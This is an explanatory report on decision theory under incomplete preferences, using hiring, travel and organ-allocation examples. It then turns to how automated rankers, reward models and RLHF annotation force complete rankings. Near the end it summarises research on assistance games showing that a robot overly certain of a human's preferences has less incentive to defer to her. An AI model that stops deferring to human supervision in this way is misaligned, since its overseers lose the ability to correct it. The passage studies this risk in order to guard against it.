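An employer who compared candidates only criterion by criterion could not rule out Cleo, because Ana has less promise than she does, and Ben and Dev have less experience. But Ana's lead over Cleo is 1.5w − 0.5, which is positive whenever w is above one third, so Ana beats her at every admissible weight. Dev does too, because Cleo would need a weight above 0.733 to overtake him. The employer can therefore reject Cleo without knowing exactly how much experience matters. A single weighted score would rank all four candidates, but Wang (2025)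 points out in *AI Agents and Hard Choices* that using one presupposes completeness.

The range of weights represents different things depending on why the choice is open. For Broome, each weight would be one way of making "better candidate" precise. If Forrester is right that there is always a correct ranking, one weight in the range is correct and the employer cannot know which. She could then treat the weight like any other uncertain quantity. If she thinks every weight from 0.4 to 0.7 is equally likely, she can use the average, 0.55, at which Ben scores 6.8, Ana 6.65 and Dev 6.6, so she should hire Ben. If she had reason to think the higher weights more likely, so that the average rose above 0.571, she should hire Ana. This method replaces the question of how much experience matters with the question of how likely each answer is, which may not be easier to settle.

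### Which candidates the employer may choose

An employer who does not treat the weights as uncertain needs another rule. No candidate is best, so the usual advice to choose the best one does not apply. The economist Amartya Sen recommends a weaker standard, maximality, which permits any option that no available alternative beats. Cleo fails it because Ana and Dev both beat her. Ana, Ben and Dev pass. Ana ranks above Dev only when w is above 0.533, and Ben ranks above him only when w is below 0.6, so neither beats Dev across the whole range.

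The philosopher Isaac Levi proposed a stricter rule, which permits only options that are best under at least one admissible weighting. Ana and Ben still pass, but Dev does not. Ben scores higher than Dev when the weight is below 0.571, Ana does when it is above 0.571, and at 0.571 both score 6.71 to Dev's 6.6.

Hiring Dev has some merit because his score never falls below 6.6, whereas Ana's and Ben's each fall to 6.2 at their least favourable weight. An employer who wants a result that looks acceptable from every reasonable point of view may see him as a sensible compromise.

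An employer who hires Dev will have trouble explaining her choice. If Ana asks why Dev got the job, the employer can say that he is the better candidate if experience counts for less than 0.533. If Ben asks, she can say that Dev is better if experience counts for more than 0.6. Each answer relies on an admissible weight, but no single weight supports both. An employer who hires Ben can give every rejected candidate the same explanation, because Ben beats them all at w = 0.5, for example. That seems a good reason to prefer Levi's rule when the person choosing owes the others an explanation.

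Levi's rule gains further support if the employer can toss a coin. A fair toss between Ana and Ben has an expected score of 6.5 for experience and 7 for promise, for a total of 7 − 0.5w. This ranges from 6.8 to 6.65, so the toss beats Dev at every admissible weight. If the employer values gambles by their expected scores, she must prefer the toss to hiring Dev, so even maximality rules him out once the toss is available.

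But this conclusion is odd, because the toss will select either Ana or Ben, and the employer does not think that either is better than Dev. Lederman generalizes this into a principle, Negative Dominance, on which one gamble is better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. He illustrates it with a consumer who has no preference between keeping what she has and trading two oranges for four apples, or between keeping what she has and trading two apples for four oranges. A coin toss between these trades gives her, on average, one extra apple and one extra orange, which she would certainly like. But she will actually get one of the two trades, and she does not prefer either to what she has.

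Lederman proves that, given some natural assumptions, a person with incomplete preferences over a rich enough range of outcomes cannot satisfy both Negative Dominance and independence. He gives up independence and shows that a consistent theory is possible without it. Someone who agrees with him can keep Dev on the list. But she must then deny that the toss is better than Dev, even though the toss scores higher on every weighting of experience she considers reasonable. This is hard to defend if those weightings are her only basis for comparing the two.

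### The money pump

The rules so far concern a single choice. Over a series of choices, a person with incomplete preferences can apparently end up with a worse option without making a mistake at any step. Suppose the traveller has a ticket for the week in Iceland with the better meal, A+. A travel agent offers to exchange it for the week in Seoul, B. She has no preference between them, so she may accept. The agent then offers to exchange Seoul for the ordinary week in Iceland, A. Again she has no preference, so she may accept. If she accepts both offers, she ends up with A, when she could have kept A+ by doing nothing.

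This could not happen to someone who was indifferent between A+ and B. She would prefer B to A, because A is worse than A+, and would refuse the second exchange. The traveller is vulnerable because she still has no preference when A+ is replaced by the slightly worse A.

*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) uses cases like this to argue that rationality requires completeness. In the best-known money pump, someone with cyclic preferences, who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, pays for each exchange and ends up with her original option and less money. Her preferences require her to accept each offer, whereas the traveller's preferences allowed her to refuse either exchange. Gustafsson calls a scheme like the travel agent's non-forcing and admits that it is a poor way to make money, since the traveller might keep the ticket to Seoul. But the traveller still has a problem if she can follow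 her preferences correctly at every step and end up with something worse than she had.

One reply is that she should think ahead. If she knows about both offers from the start, she can see that accepting the first will leave her with either B or A. She prefers neither to A+, and A is worse than A+, so she should refuse the first exchange. Gustafsson defends this kind of precaution and agrees that it blocks the simple scheme. But he also describes a version in which, whichever first move the traveller makes, she may later accept something worse than she could have had. He then constructs a more complicated series of offers that is supposed to force a loss on anyone who takes the precaution.

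Another reply is to adopt a rule, such as never accepting something worse than an option one has already given up. The traveller can then exchange A+ for Seoul, and the rule stops her from taking A afterwards. Gustafsson objects that the rule makes her second choice depend on options she no longer has. He assumes that whether a choice is rational depends only on what a person can still get. A+ is gone by the time of the second offer, so on this assumption it should be as irrelevant as money already spent.

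It is less clear that the traveller has to accept this. "I gave up a better week in Iceland to go to Seoul, so I won't settle for a worse one now" is an ordinary thing to say, and it does not sound confused. Her rule makes her act as if Seoul were at least as good as A+, but only for this series of offers, so it does not amount to having complete preferences. If the same choice came up next year, she could keep the ticket to Iceland. The money pump therefore gives her a reason to remember what she has turned down, but it does not prove that she must rank every pair of options.

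An observer without that context might wrongly conclude that she was choosing badly. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, make this point about people who help train AI systems by picking the better of two answers. Someone who has to pick but cannot rank the answers may pick differently next time and look irrational.

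### Hare's sealed options

In *Take the sugar*, Hare (2010) identifies a different kind of problem, which arises when people do not know which option is which. He considers someone who has no preference between A and B, and who would still have none if either were slightly improved. Suppose a traveller feels this way about tickets to Iceland and Seoul. A travel agent tosses a fair coin to decide which ticket goes in which of two envelopes, seals both, and attaches a voucher for a better meal to the left one. The traveller may take either envelope. Must she take the one with the voucher?

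It seems that she must choose the left envelope. It gives her an even chance of the improved Iceland trip (A+) or the improved Seoul trip (B+), while the right one gives her an even chance of A or B. Her chance of each destination is the same either way, but the left envelope also gets her a better meal. Using a set of utility functions leads to the same answer, because every function that values the voucher gives the left envelope a higher expected utility.

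But she can also reason from what the envelopes might contain. If Iceland is on the left, she is choosing between A+ and B and has no preference. If Seoul is on the left, she is choosing between B+ and A and again has no preference. She knows that opening the envelopes would leave her without a preference, so it is hard to see why she should have one now.

Hare calls these two ways of reasoning Prospectism, which is based on the overall chances, and Deferentialism, which allows people to adopt the attitude they would have if they knew all the facts. A review of Hare's later book, *The Limits of Kindness*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews applies both to a rescue. Suppose you would have no preference between saving one stranger in three hours and saving another in two and a half. If you do not know which stranger would take longer to save, Prospectism requires the quicker rescue, while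 Deferentialism still allows you to have no preference.

Hare sides with Prospectism. *Share the Sugar* (Tarsney, Lederman and Spears, 2024) reports that Ralf Bader and Rabinowicz also reject the principle behind Deferentialism, while Miriam Schoenfield and Ryan Doody are among those who accept it. The main argument against the principle is that it conflicts with stochastic dominance, one of the most widely accepted principles in decision theory. Roughly, stochastic dominance ranks one gamble above another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of value and a better chance of reaching some level. The left envelope meets this condition.

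Deferentialism is also less well supported than it first appears. Deferring to one's better-informed self is usually sensible because that self would know which option to prefer. The traveller's better-informed self would have no preference, so she would not object to taking the voucher. The deferentialist has to show that leaving the voucher behind would be just as reasonable, and the fact that she would not mind is weak evidence for that.

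One can reject Deferentialism and still accept Negative Dominance, the principle that counts in Dev's favour. Deferentialism compares what the two envelopes contain on each result of the coin toss, whereas Negative Dominance compares every possible outcome of one gamble with every possible outcome of the other. Since A+ is better than A, Negative Dominance allows the left envelope to be better than the right one.

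Tarsney and colleagues argue that incomparability causes trouble even with this weaker principle. Imagine that two people could each become an artist or a banker, and that neither life is better than the other or equal to it, even if the artist's life improves slightly. A fair coin will decide what happens, and someone must choose between two arrangements:

| | Heads | Tails |
| --- | --- | --- |
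| First arrangement | One artist, one banker | The same two careers, swapped |
| Second arrangement | Two artists with slightly better lives | Two bankers |

Under either arrangement, each person has an even chance of each career. The second is better for both of them, because an artist's life will be slightly better than under the first. It therefore seems better overall. But if the two lives are incomparable, an outcome with one artist and one banker is plausibly incomparable both with two artists and with two bankers. Then no possible outcome of the second arrangement is better than any possible outcome of the first, so Negative Dominance implies that the second arrangement is not better.

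Tarsney and colleagues present this as an argument against incomparability, but they acknowledge that its defenders can reject Negative Dominance. They think this is the most natural response, especially for people who understand an incomplete ranking as indeterminacy between several complete ones. Anyone who rejects Negative Dominance must also give up Deferentialism, which implies it. The employer with a range of weights has already given up Deferentialism if she prefers tossing a coin between Ana and Ben to hiring Dev.

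## Picking, sharpening the standard, or committing

Levi's rule leaves the employer with two eligible candidates, Ana and Ben, for one job. She could pick one arbitrarily, or fix an exact weight for experience and hire whoever ranks higher. If Chang is right, she could also commit herself to something one of them offers and so create a reason to hire that person. If Ben gets the job and Ana asks why, the employer's answer will depend on which method she used.

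### Picking

In a 1977 article, the philosophers Edna Ullmann-Margalit and Sidney Morgenbesser distinguished picking from choosing. According to *Hard Choices*, they held that a rational person picks when her options are equally good, because her reasons do not determine which one she should take. Shoppers pick when they take one of several identical cans of beans from a shelf.

Chang reserves "picking" for ties and calls an arbitrary selection between incomparable options "plumping". Picking is reasonable because the person has compared her options and found them equal. Someone who plumps has reached no conclusion about how her options compare, so Chang thinks she is not exercising rational agency at all. The employer cannot cite a tie, because Ana and Ben are not equal. She can honestly tell Ana, "Neither of you was better, and I picked Ben," but then Ana learns that she lost for no reason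 that distinguishes her from Ben.

Raz thinks that a mere want can make such a selection rational, even though it is not a reason that counts in the comparison. For example, if a pear and a banana are incomparable and someone happens to want the pear, her wanting it can make taking it rational. Chang objects that the want either mattered to the comparison already or did not. If it did, Raz counts it twice, and one could just as well count the banana's potassium twice. If it did not, he has switched to a different choice, in which wants matter.

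In private life, switching isn't obviously wrong. A diner who finds that neither dessert is better can ask which she fancies. The employer has less freedom, because Ana and Ben applied for a job that she is supposed to fill on merit. If she says that she simply liked Ben more, she may be telling the truth, but Ana didn't know she would be judged on that.

### When a coin is permissible

Chang claims in *Human in the Loop!* that a coin flip can settle some open choices but not others. She calls a selection intrinsically permissible if the relation between the options makes it permissible, and extrinsically permissible if something else does, such as the time it saves. On her view, flipping a coin is always intrinsically permissible under uncertainty, which she compares to choosing between two black boxes. It is also intrinsically permissible between incomparable options, because they lie outside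 the scope of rational choice, and in cases of indeterminacy, because one may sharpen a vague concept either way. But it is never intrinsically permissible in what she calls a hard choice, one between options on a par.

Chang allows a coin toss in too many cases of uncertainty. An employer whose best estimate of the correct weight favours Ana has a reason to hire her and should not toss a coin. The black-box example suggests that Chang means a more balanced uncertainty, where nothing favours either box and nobody can look inside.

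Chang's prohibition is most convincing for careers. *Hard Choices* calls it intrinsically irrational to choose between law and philosophy by flipping a coin, and most people would find that strange. But Chang also says that desserts, hairstyles and toaster ovens can present hard choices, and a diner who tosses a coin between pie and sorbet does not seem irrational. Chang could reply that the toss is only extrinsically permissible, because it saves time. But the same reply could be given for almost any acceptable toss, which makes the prohibition difficult to test.

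The prohibition is also in tension with Chang's view that a person facing a hard choice may drift, which means choosing an option intentionally without putting herself behind it. Someone might drift into law because it is the safest path or would please her parents. Suppose someone else tosses a coin, gets heads and goes to law school for the salary. She too acts on an existing reason without committing to it, and the coin has only determined which reason she acts on. It is hard to see why this would be irrational if drifting is rational.

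Chang seems right that neither a coin toss nor a decree can establish how two careers compare. But someone can toss a coin to choose between them without claiming afterwards that law was the better career.

### Sharpening the standard

If Broome is right that "better" is vague, the employer can adopt one of its permissible precise meanings. Philosophers call this precisification. For example, she could set the weight on experience at 0.5, which puts Ben ahead. She can then tell Ana, "We gave experience and promise equal weight, and Ben scored higher."

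This explains why Ben came out ahead of Ana, and Ana can check the arithmetic. But if Ana asks why the two criteria had equal weight, the employer has to admit that a weight of 0.6 was also permissible and would have put Ana ahead. The employer misleads Ana if she presents 0.5 as the correct weight. She also misleads Ana if she decided she wanted Ben and then looked for a weight that favoured him, because then she picked Ben and the calculation played no part in the decision.

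Chang doubts that the weight is a matter of meaning. In her chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, she argues that people who trade off the components of justice differently often disagree about what justice requires, rather than just sharpening a vague word in different ways. By the same reasoning, an employer who sets the weight at 0.5 takes a position on what the job needs and should be able to say something in its defence, even if she could have defended 0.6 equally well. This demand seems sensible whether or not Broome is right about vagueness.

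### Committing

Chang's own account of how to choose uses two kinds of reasons. Given reasons come from facts outside the will, such as a lawyer's steady income, while will-based reasons come from the agent's commitment. In *Hard Choices*, she argues that when the given reasons are on a par, a person can commit to some feature of one option and so create a new reason to choose it. Someone who commits to the intellectual excitement of philosophy may then have most reason, all things considered, to become a philosopher.

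Committing in this sense differs from promising, because nobody else has to accept or even know about the commitment. It also differs from merely deciding, since a person who drifts into law has decided on law without committing to it. A commitment doesn't bind the person who makes it for the future, and she can withdraw it a moment later if she finds she can no longer stand behind it.

Chang thinks that if all reasons were given, being rational would only mean discovering and following them, and people would have no part in determining what they have most reason to do. She also rejects the opposite view, associated with followers of Kant, that the will is the only source of practical reasons. That view would give people too much freedom, because they could will themselves reasons to maim and murder.

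On Chang's account, the would-be clarinetist can answer "Why music?" with "Because I have committed myself to it." This is a real reason, but it did not exist until she committed. If someone asks why she committed to music rather than to a steady income, she has no further reason that settles the matter, because Chang holds that reasons do not guide the act of committing.

The bootstrapping objection is that if willing something can create a reason for it, a person seems able to justify any choice just by willing it. Chang replies that given reasons limit the power to commit. Committing to murder cannot create a reason that makes it the thing to do, because the given reasons already rule it out. Elson compares the given reasons to the fences of a playground, inside which the agent may create reasons as she likes.

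Elson points out that this reply works only against the worry about terrible reasons. Someone who doubts that willing can create reasons at all will doubt it inside the playground too. People can create reasons by changing the facts. If Elson promises to give you £10, the promise gives him a reason to do so that he lacked before. It is much less clear that he could create one just by willing it.

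Chang defends the power to commit by arguing that commitment essentially involves willing something to be a reason, and so cannot be reduced to beliefs, desires or plans. Anyone who wills this presupposes that she can succeed, just as someone who stipulates a word's meaning presupposes that the word can acquire that meaning. Chang also finds it implausible that the reason comes from an independent principle that the commitment merely triggers, as she thinks happens with promises.

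Much of the argument depends on the comparison with stipulation, which isn't very strong. People who cast spells also presuppose that spells can work, but that doesn't show that they do. Chang also cites studies that found differences in brain activity between people following external reasons and people choosing by an internal activity such as willing. These suggest that there are two ways of choosing, but not that either creates reasons.

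A less contentious account explains what happens after the choice. Once the clarinetist has found a teacher and arranged her week around practice, she has ordinary reasons to continue that she did not have before. Tenenbaum sees some truth in Chang's view here, because people who pursue an end over time make it more specific, which changes how they should continue. But these later reasons cannot explain why she chose music. If Chang is wrong about commitment, the explanation is that she chose music for what it offers and could reasonably have chosen law.

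### What makes the choice hard

Chang treats the difficulty of these choices as evidence for her view. House hunters who conclude that neither of two houses is better usually keep thinking, and this does not seem irrational. As Elson reconstructs her argument, more thought would waste time if it could only confirm that neither house is better, so perhaps its purpose is to create reasons.

Elson has a simpler explanation. While planning a trip to Texas, he found what seemed to be the best travel insurance policy but kept searching before he bought it. The extra searching made him more likely to find the best policy and reassured him that he wasn't making a costly mistake. House hunters may keep thinking for similar reasons, since they could be wrong to think that neither house is better.

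Tenenbaum distinguishes several ways a choice can be hard. Affectively hard choices are painful to make. A man who must abandon his dying grandmother to save his children from the Nazis may know exactly what to do and still find it devastating. Tenenbaum credits Andreou with a compelling argument that this kind of hardness is not limited to options without a ranking. Volitionally hard choices, such as agreeing to surgery without adequate anaesthetic, take great willpower, and they too can have an obvious right answer.

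Tenenbaum is mainly interested in deliberative difficulty, which he illustrates with Mary, an academic considering early retirement. She has advised many colleagues on the same decision and has always found that neither retiring nor staying was better. She is practically certain that the same is true for her. If that were all she needed to know, she could pick at once, but it would be bizarre for her to retire without thinking about her own case.

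He doubts that Chang can explain what Mary still has to think about. If given reasons favoured committing to retirement, then retiring would have been the better option from the start. If Mary needs created reasons to guide her commitment, the same problem arises about how she creates those. So at this stage she cannot be weighing reasons for and against retirement in the ordinary way, yet people in her position seem to do that.

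Tenenbaum's own explanation is that a rational choice must rest on the grounds that make it right, a requirement he takes from Kant. He describes a menu with a very tasty soufflé, very healthy raw broccoli and an asparagus soup that is fairly tasty and fairly healthy. It makes sense to order the soup because it is both tasty and healthy, but not for its taste alone, since the soufflé tastes better. Similarly, Mary might retire to spend more time with her family in Minnesota because she has overlooked a new policy that would let her live there and keep working. Retiring was permissible, but her reason was a bad one.

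This requires the employer to do more than check that both candidates are eligible. She may hire Ana, but she can't defend that choice by citing Ana's promise, because promise favours Ben. Her defence has to mention Ana's experience.

Tenenbaum concedes that he has no conclusive argument for the Kantian requirement. He asks readers to imagine Jeri, who marries, divorces and chooses a career on the instructions of a planner. The planner consistently assures Jeri that the choices are right but explains very little about why. Something seems wrong with living like this even if the planner is always right. Decisions that affect other people raise an additional problem, because those people may ask why and Jeri would have no grounds to give.

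### Deciding for other people

Most of Chang's examples concern the chooser's own life. She says in *Hard Choices* that commitments help to make someone the particular rational agent she is, and a clarinetist needs nobody's permission for that. A doctor who commits to urgency and gives the organ to the more urgent patient may also be shaping who she is, but the other patient goes without the organ. If he asks why, "Because I put myself behind urgency" may be true, but it gives him no reason to accept the result, since his prospects should not depend on what kind of doctor she wants to be.

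Chang describes the power to commit without making an exception for people who decide on behalf of others. But even if the doctor can create a reason for herself, she still needs the authority to act on it when doing so disadvantages someone else. This authority varies with the role. The founder of a small firm can probably commit it to hiring promising beginners, because she decides what the firm is for. A recruiter who fills posts for a public agency cannot do this on her own, although the agency might be entitled to adopt such a policy.

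Changes of mind also look different in official decisions. In Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Chang argues that people who change careers can end up with something worse than they could have had, like the traveller who traded away her better ticket. She calls this loss "normative leakage" and thinks it is rationally permissible because people need room to change direction. Broome thinks that someone who chooses this way has definitely made a mistake, since on every sharpening of "better" at least one of the two choices was wrong, even if nothing determines which.

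A person may reasonably accept such a loss in order to run her own life. But suppose a health agency chose one screening programme over another, then replaced its choice with a slightly worse version of the programme it had rejected. Patients would bear the loss and gain nothing from the agency's freedom to change its mind. So even if Chang is right about private choices, officials have a stronger reason than individuals to stay consistent.

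### Rules and procedures

In his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's collection, Herlitz examines how to choose under what he calls nondeterminacy, when it is not determinately true that either option is better or that the two are equal. This report calls that reasons underdetermination, whatever explains it. Herlitz considers a minimum standard that, like Levi's rule, would leave only Ana and Ben eligible.

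Herlitz gives several reasons to think that everyone, including officials, needs more than this minimum. For instance, each of the traveller's exchanges would meet it, although together they leave her worse off. He also thinks that showing that no alternative is better is a weaker justification for an option than showing that the option is at least as good as every alternative.

One remedy is to add a second step, which uses a further criterion to rank the options that pass the first. Herlitz reads Chang's commitments this way, with the created reason as the further criterion. The philosopher Norman Daniels proposes a public version for health policy. When substantive principles do not fully rank the policies, policymakers would go through a deliberative process and apply the criteria that emerge from it.

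Herlitz uses an example about wine to show that the second step can go wrong. The job candidates can illustrate the same problem. Suppose the employer is choosing among Ana, Ben and Cleo and uses the earliest starting date as a tie-breaker. Cleo could start first, then Ben, then Ana. Ana beats Cleo at every admissible weight, so Cleo is ruled out, and Ben gets the job because he can start before Ana.

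Now suppose Ana withdraws before the decision. Cleo is back in contention because she outscores Ben whenever the weight on experience is above about 0.636. Neither beats the other across the whole range of weights, so starting date is the tiebreaker, and Cleo gets the job. Ben loses it because Ana, whom he would have beaten, withdrew.

This violates basic contraction consistency, the principle that an option permissible in a larger set remains permissible when other options are removed. Many theorists regard it as a requirement of rationality. Comparing the candidates in pairs does not help. Ana ranks above Cleo on fitness for the job, but Cleo ranks above Ben and Ben above Ana on starting dates, so every candidate ranks below another.

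The problem disappears if the second step sharpens the original standard instead of adding an unrelated one. If experience has a weight of 0.5, Ben outscores both Ana and Cleo, so he gets the job whether or not Ana withdraws. Herlitz adds that someone who commits to the same sharpening for all her choices also avoids getting something worse than she could have had.

His result limits what a fair procedure can contribute. A hiring panel that deliberates as Daniels suggests might agree on a weight for experience, or agree to favour whoever can start soonest. The panel could be equally open and careful either way, but only the agreement on a weight is sure to protect Ben from losing the job because Ana withdrew. An employer who had announced the starting-date rule beforehand could tell Ben that he knew the terms, but she would still find it hard to explain why Ana's withdrawal should count against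 him.

A rule that meets Herlitz's condition gives an official a better answer than a personal commitment does. Suppose a hospital decides in advance to put urgency first when the reasons leave a choice between patients open. The doctor can then tell the second patient, "We had already agreed to put urgency first, and his case was more urgent." This explains why the other patient got the organ, and it is true even if the hospital did not have to put urgency first. The doctor should also be able to explain why urgency matters, or she will be in much the same position as Jeri.

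The patient can still ask why the hospital did not adopt a rule that favoured likely years of life. If the reasons permitted either rule, nobody can truthfully tell him that the hospital chose the better one. But the hospital can tell him who adopted the rule, what they considered and whether patients had a say. It can also say that nobody adopted the rule to pass him over, since the people who adopted it did not know who the patients would be. It could not say this of a rule the doctor made up after seeing both patients, even if that rule also put urgency first.

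## How automated systems turn an open choice into a ranking

Suppose the employer gives the four applications to a program that ranks candidates. The program needs each candidate's score on each criterion and a weight for each criterion. It multiplies every score by its weight, adds up the results for each candidate and sorts the candidates by their totals. Engineers call the multiplying and adding scalarisation, because it turns several numbers into one.

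With a weight of 0.55 on experience, Ana's total is 8 × 0.55 + 5 × 0.45 = 6.65 and Ben's is 5 × 0.55 + 9 × 0.45 = 6.80, so the program puts Ben first. With a weight of 0.60, Ana gets 6.80 and Ben 6.60, so it puts Ana first. Both weights are consistent with the reasons. Either way, the employer sees a winner with a score of 6.80 and no sign that a slightly different weight would have reversed the order.

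The size of the lead doesn't help her either. A candidate who scored 0.1 more than Ben on both criteria would beat him by only 0.1, but at every weight. Ana's lead at 0.60 is twice as large and disappears if the weight drops below 0.571. The program can report a tie, as it would for Ben and Dev at 0.60, where both score 6.60, but it cannot report that two candidates are not equal and neither is better.

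### Who sets the weights

A self-driving car's planning program repeatedly selects a path from a set of candidates. Wang explains that the standard method scores each path by adding up weighted terms for safety, comfort, progress, lane-centring and energy use, then selects the path with the best total score. Engineers set the weights by running test scenarios, and much of the technical research is about finding ranges of weights that work reliably in different driving conditions. According to Wang, nobody claims that these weights express a defensible view about how to distribute risk.

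Wang contrasts this with a study of liver allocation in the United States by Bertsimas and colleagues. Sharing livers over a wider area helps the sickest patients get them wherever they live, but longer journeys can damage the organ. The team used historical records to simulate hundreds of policies. One type ranks every candidate in the country by medical urgency, minus a fixed penalty for distance from the donor hospital. The team recorded how each policy affected total deaths, regional differences in access, transport distance and how ill the recipients were. They left the choice between the best policies to policymakers.

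In both cases, people settle the trade-off before any decision arises. When a liver becomes available, the program ranks the patients without anyone reconsidering how much distance should count. Whoever chooses the distance penalty can see roughly how many deaths and how much regional inequality each value would produce, whereas the engineers choose their weights mainly by how well the car drives.

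### The Identification Problem

Wang argues in the April 2026 version of the paper that current AI agents cannot recognise hard choices, and calls this the Identification Problem. Hard choices in Wang's sense are cases of reasons underdetermination, because Wang calls their options incommensurable and sets aside cases where the chooser is merely uncertain. Wang thinks that people can often recognise hard choices, but that a system designed to find the optimal option cannot. A weighted sum, for instance, presupposes completeness, meaning that for any two options, either one is better or they are equally good.

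Pareto optimisation uses no weights. It discards an option if some alternative is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, and keeps the rest. It would therefore keep Cleo, whom only the admissible weights rule out. In Wang's more extreme example, an agent's objectives include both preventing atrocities and eating cake. Preventing the Holocaust and having a piece of cake are then both Pareto optimal, although nobody would find it hard to choose between them.

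Pareto optimisation also cannot distinguish hard choices from ties. Wang imagines a consumer who can have three apples and four oranges or one apple and seven oranges. Each bundle has more of one fruit, so both are Pareto optimal. The consumer may be exactly indifferent between them or may have no ranking, and the method returns the same two bundles in either case. Engineers mostly use it to eliminate bad options before a further step. Wang objects that no later step recovers the distinction, not that the method fails to choose.

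Another idea is to identify hard choices by measuring entropy, or how evenly a system spreads its probabilities over the options. If a system gives two options a 50 per cent chance each, the entropy is 1 bit, the maximum for two options. If it gives them 10 and 90 per cent, the entropy is about 0.47 bits. High entropy is not a reliable sign of a hard choice because, as Wang points out, a system would also have high entropy if the options were equal or if it lacked information. Low entropy does not rule out a hard choice either. A system that has learned always to put urgency first will select the more urgent patient with near certainty, even if the reasons also permit choosing the other.

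These arguments show that the usual methods do not report that a choice is open, but they do not rule out a program that does. A program could calculate the totals for every weight from 0.4 to 0.7 and report that Ana and Ben each lead in part of the range. Wang proposes a similar design. However, someone would have to set the limits of 0.4 and 0.7, because the candidates' scores do not contain them.

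### Fixed weights as a convention

A fixed weighting could be defended as a sensible convention. The employer may settle on 0.55 in advance, as the hospital settled on putting urgency first, and the program applies the same standard to every candidate. Unlike the traveller, the program also cannot end up with a worse option through a series of exchanges, because its preferences are complete.

Wang accepts much of this reply. People have long let ordinary computer programs make choices for them without requiring the programs to recognise hard choices, and they seem happy to do so. Wang thinks it would be a double standard to hold the same inability against AI systems. The problem is more pressing with AI only because these systems are often more general and less directly supervised. Wang also agrees that some systems should not stop for hard choices. A self-driving car that handed each one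 to the driver would defeat its purpose and could be dangerous.

The concession weakens one of Wang's own arguments. Wang says we would distrust Sartre's student if he found his choice easy, and that we may distrust AI agents for the same reason. But people who rank job applicants with a spreadsheet don't expect it to find anything hard, and they don't trust it less because of that.

Wang gives a better argument by imagining experts in ethics who agree and are completely certain about which values matter and how to combine them. They may still agree that no exact set of weights is correct. A system with exact weights then departs from their view, even though they have no disagreement or uncertainty for it to resolve.

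The experts could still adopt exact weights for convenience, as long as they did not mistake them for the only correct ones. So the appeal to convention works when the weights were adopted for reasons that bear on the decision and the people who use the ranking know this. A distance penalty for livers could meet these conditions. The weights in a self-driving car, as Wang describes them, probably do not, because engineers choose them for reliable driving and nobody defends them as a way to distribute risk. An employer who reads "Ben 6.80, Ana 6.65" as a discovery about who is better has also misunderstood what the program did.

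### Training on forced choices

Developers of language models often do not write down any weights. They have a model produce two answers to the same prompt and ask a person, called an annotator, which is better. They then train a second program, the reward model, to give higher scores to the answers that annotators pick, and adjust the language model so that its answers score well. The reward model commonly uses the Bradley–Terry formula:

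P(annotator picks answer 1 over answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Here r₁ and r₂ are the scores of the two answers. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that annotators will pick each answer half the time. If one score is higher by about 2.2, it predicts that they will pick that answer 90 per cent of the time.

The formula cannot represent an annotator who thinks that neither answer is better but that they are not equally good. Suppose a user asks about a worrying symptom. Answer A is thorough, answer B is reassuring, and A+ is the same as A with one confusing sentence corrected. Annotators pick A+ over A nine times out of ten. They cannot rank either version against B, so they split evenly when forced to choose. No set of scores fits all three results. If every pair comes up equally often, the best-fitting scores put B exactly halfway between A and A+. The reward model then ranks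 all three answers, predicting that annotators will pick A+ over B, and B over A, about 64 per cent of the time, even though they could not rank either pair.

Wang makes a similar point about single choices. A record that someone went to Lisbon instead of Barcelona does not show whether they preferred Lisbon, picked it arbitrarily, or found the choice hard and formed a preference after further thought.

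Benavoli and colleagues argue that forced choices could also affect whether an AI system leaves decisions to people. They study an assistance game, a simplified model in which a robot tries to serve a human but must learn what she wants from her choices. The robot can act at once, leave the decision to her or do nothing. They prove that the robot always remains under her supervision if she is fully rational. If her rationality is limited, the robot remains under her supervision only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her preferences.

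Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the model must drop the assumption that a human's preferences are complete, because a human who has to pick between incomparable answers can look irrational to the robot. Their proof concerns an idealised game, but the risk they identify is realistic. Earlier work on the same game found that a robot has less incentive to defer to a human if it is too certain about what she wants and treats her as irrational.

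Wang doubts that letting annotators say they cannot decide would be a workable remedy on a large scale, because they would need to distinguish incommensurability from uncertainty and indifference, which takes careful conceptual work. A small group of experts might manage it but would not represent the public.

Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, model a person who has several priorities, each with its own complete ranking of the options. Her priorities conflict when she has to choose between saving her mother and saving 1,000 strangers. She is indifferent between saving an old sandwich and saving a plastic bag, because none of her priorities favours either. Flanigan and Si show that formulas like Bradley–Terry treat both kinds of indecision as random noise. In their simulations, a program learned a person's priorities considerably faster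 when she could report that she was undecided, even if she didn't say whether she was conflicted or indifferent. This partly answers Wang, since annotators might give useful information without mastering the philosophical distinctions. But a report of indecision would not show whether the reasons left the choice open.

### When principles conflict

Some developers also write down principles for a model to follow. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such principles settle which of two answers is better. It applied 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", to two datasets of human choices, the harmlessness part of Anthropic's HH-RLHF and Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF. For each pair of answers, the language model GPT-4o judged whether each principle favoured one answer, the other or neither. The paper counted a pair as a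 conflict if two principles favoured different answers, and as a consensus if at least one principle favoured an answer and none opposed it. In the remaining pairs, no principle favoured either answer.

Principles conflicted in roughly 15 to 20 per cent of the pairs. In these cases, the annotator's pick determines which principle prevails. Annotators for HH-RLHF most often sided with the principles against conspiracy theories, racism and sexism, and cruelty, and less often with those favouring helpfulness and free speech. No principle prevailed in every conflict. The datasets record which answer the annotator picked but not why, so nobody can check whether the annotator weighed the principles or chose at random.

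Wang objects that a conflict between principles is essentially the same as Pareto optimality. A principle of maximising apples conflicts with one of maximising oranges whenever one bundle has more apples and the other more oranges, even if the consumer clearly prefers one bundle. Assuming that GPT-4o judged the conflicts correctly, the figure of 15 to 20 per cent is therefore better understood as an upper limit on how often conflicts among these particular principles could leave the choice underdetermined than as an estimate of how often reasons underdetermine it.

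Annotators also often rejected the answer that the principles consistently supported. They did so in 28.9 per cent of consensus cases in HH-RLHF, and in 14 to 20 per cent in PKU-SafeRLHF, depending on whether they were judging safety, helpfulness or overall quality. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which may be too harsh. An annotator could have had a good reason that none of the 21 principles covers, or GPT-4o could have misjudged which answer a principle supported.

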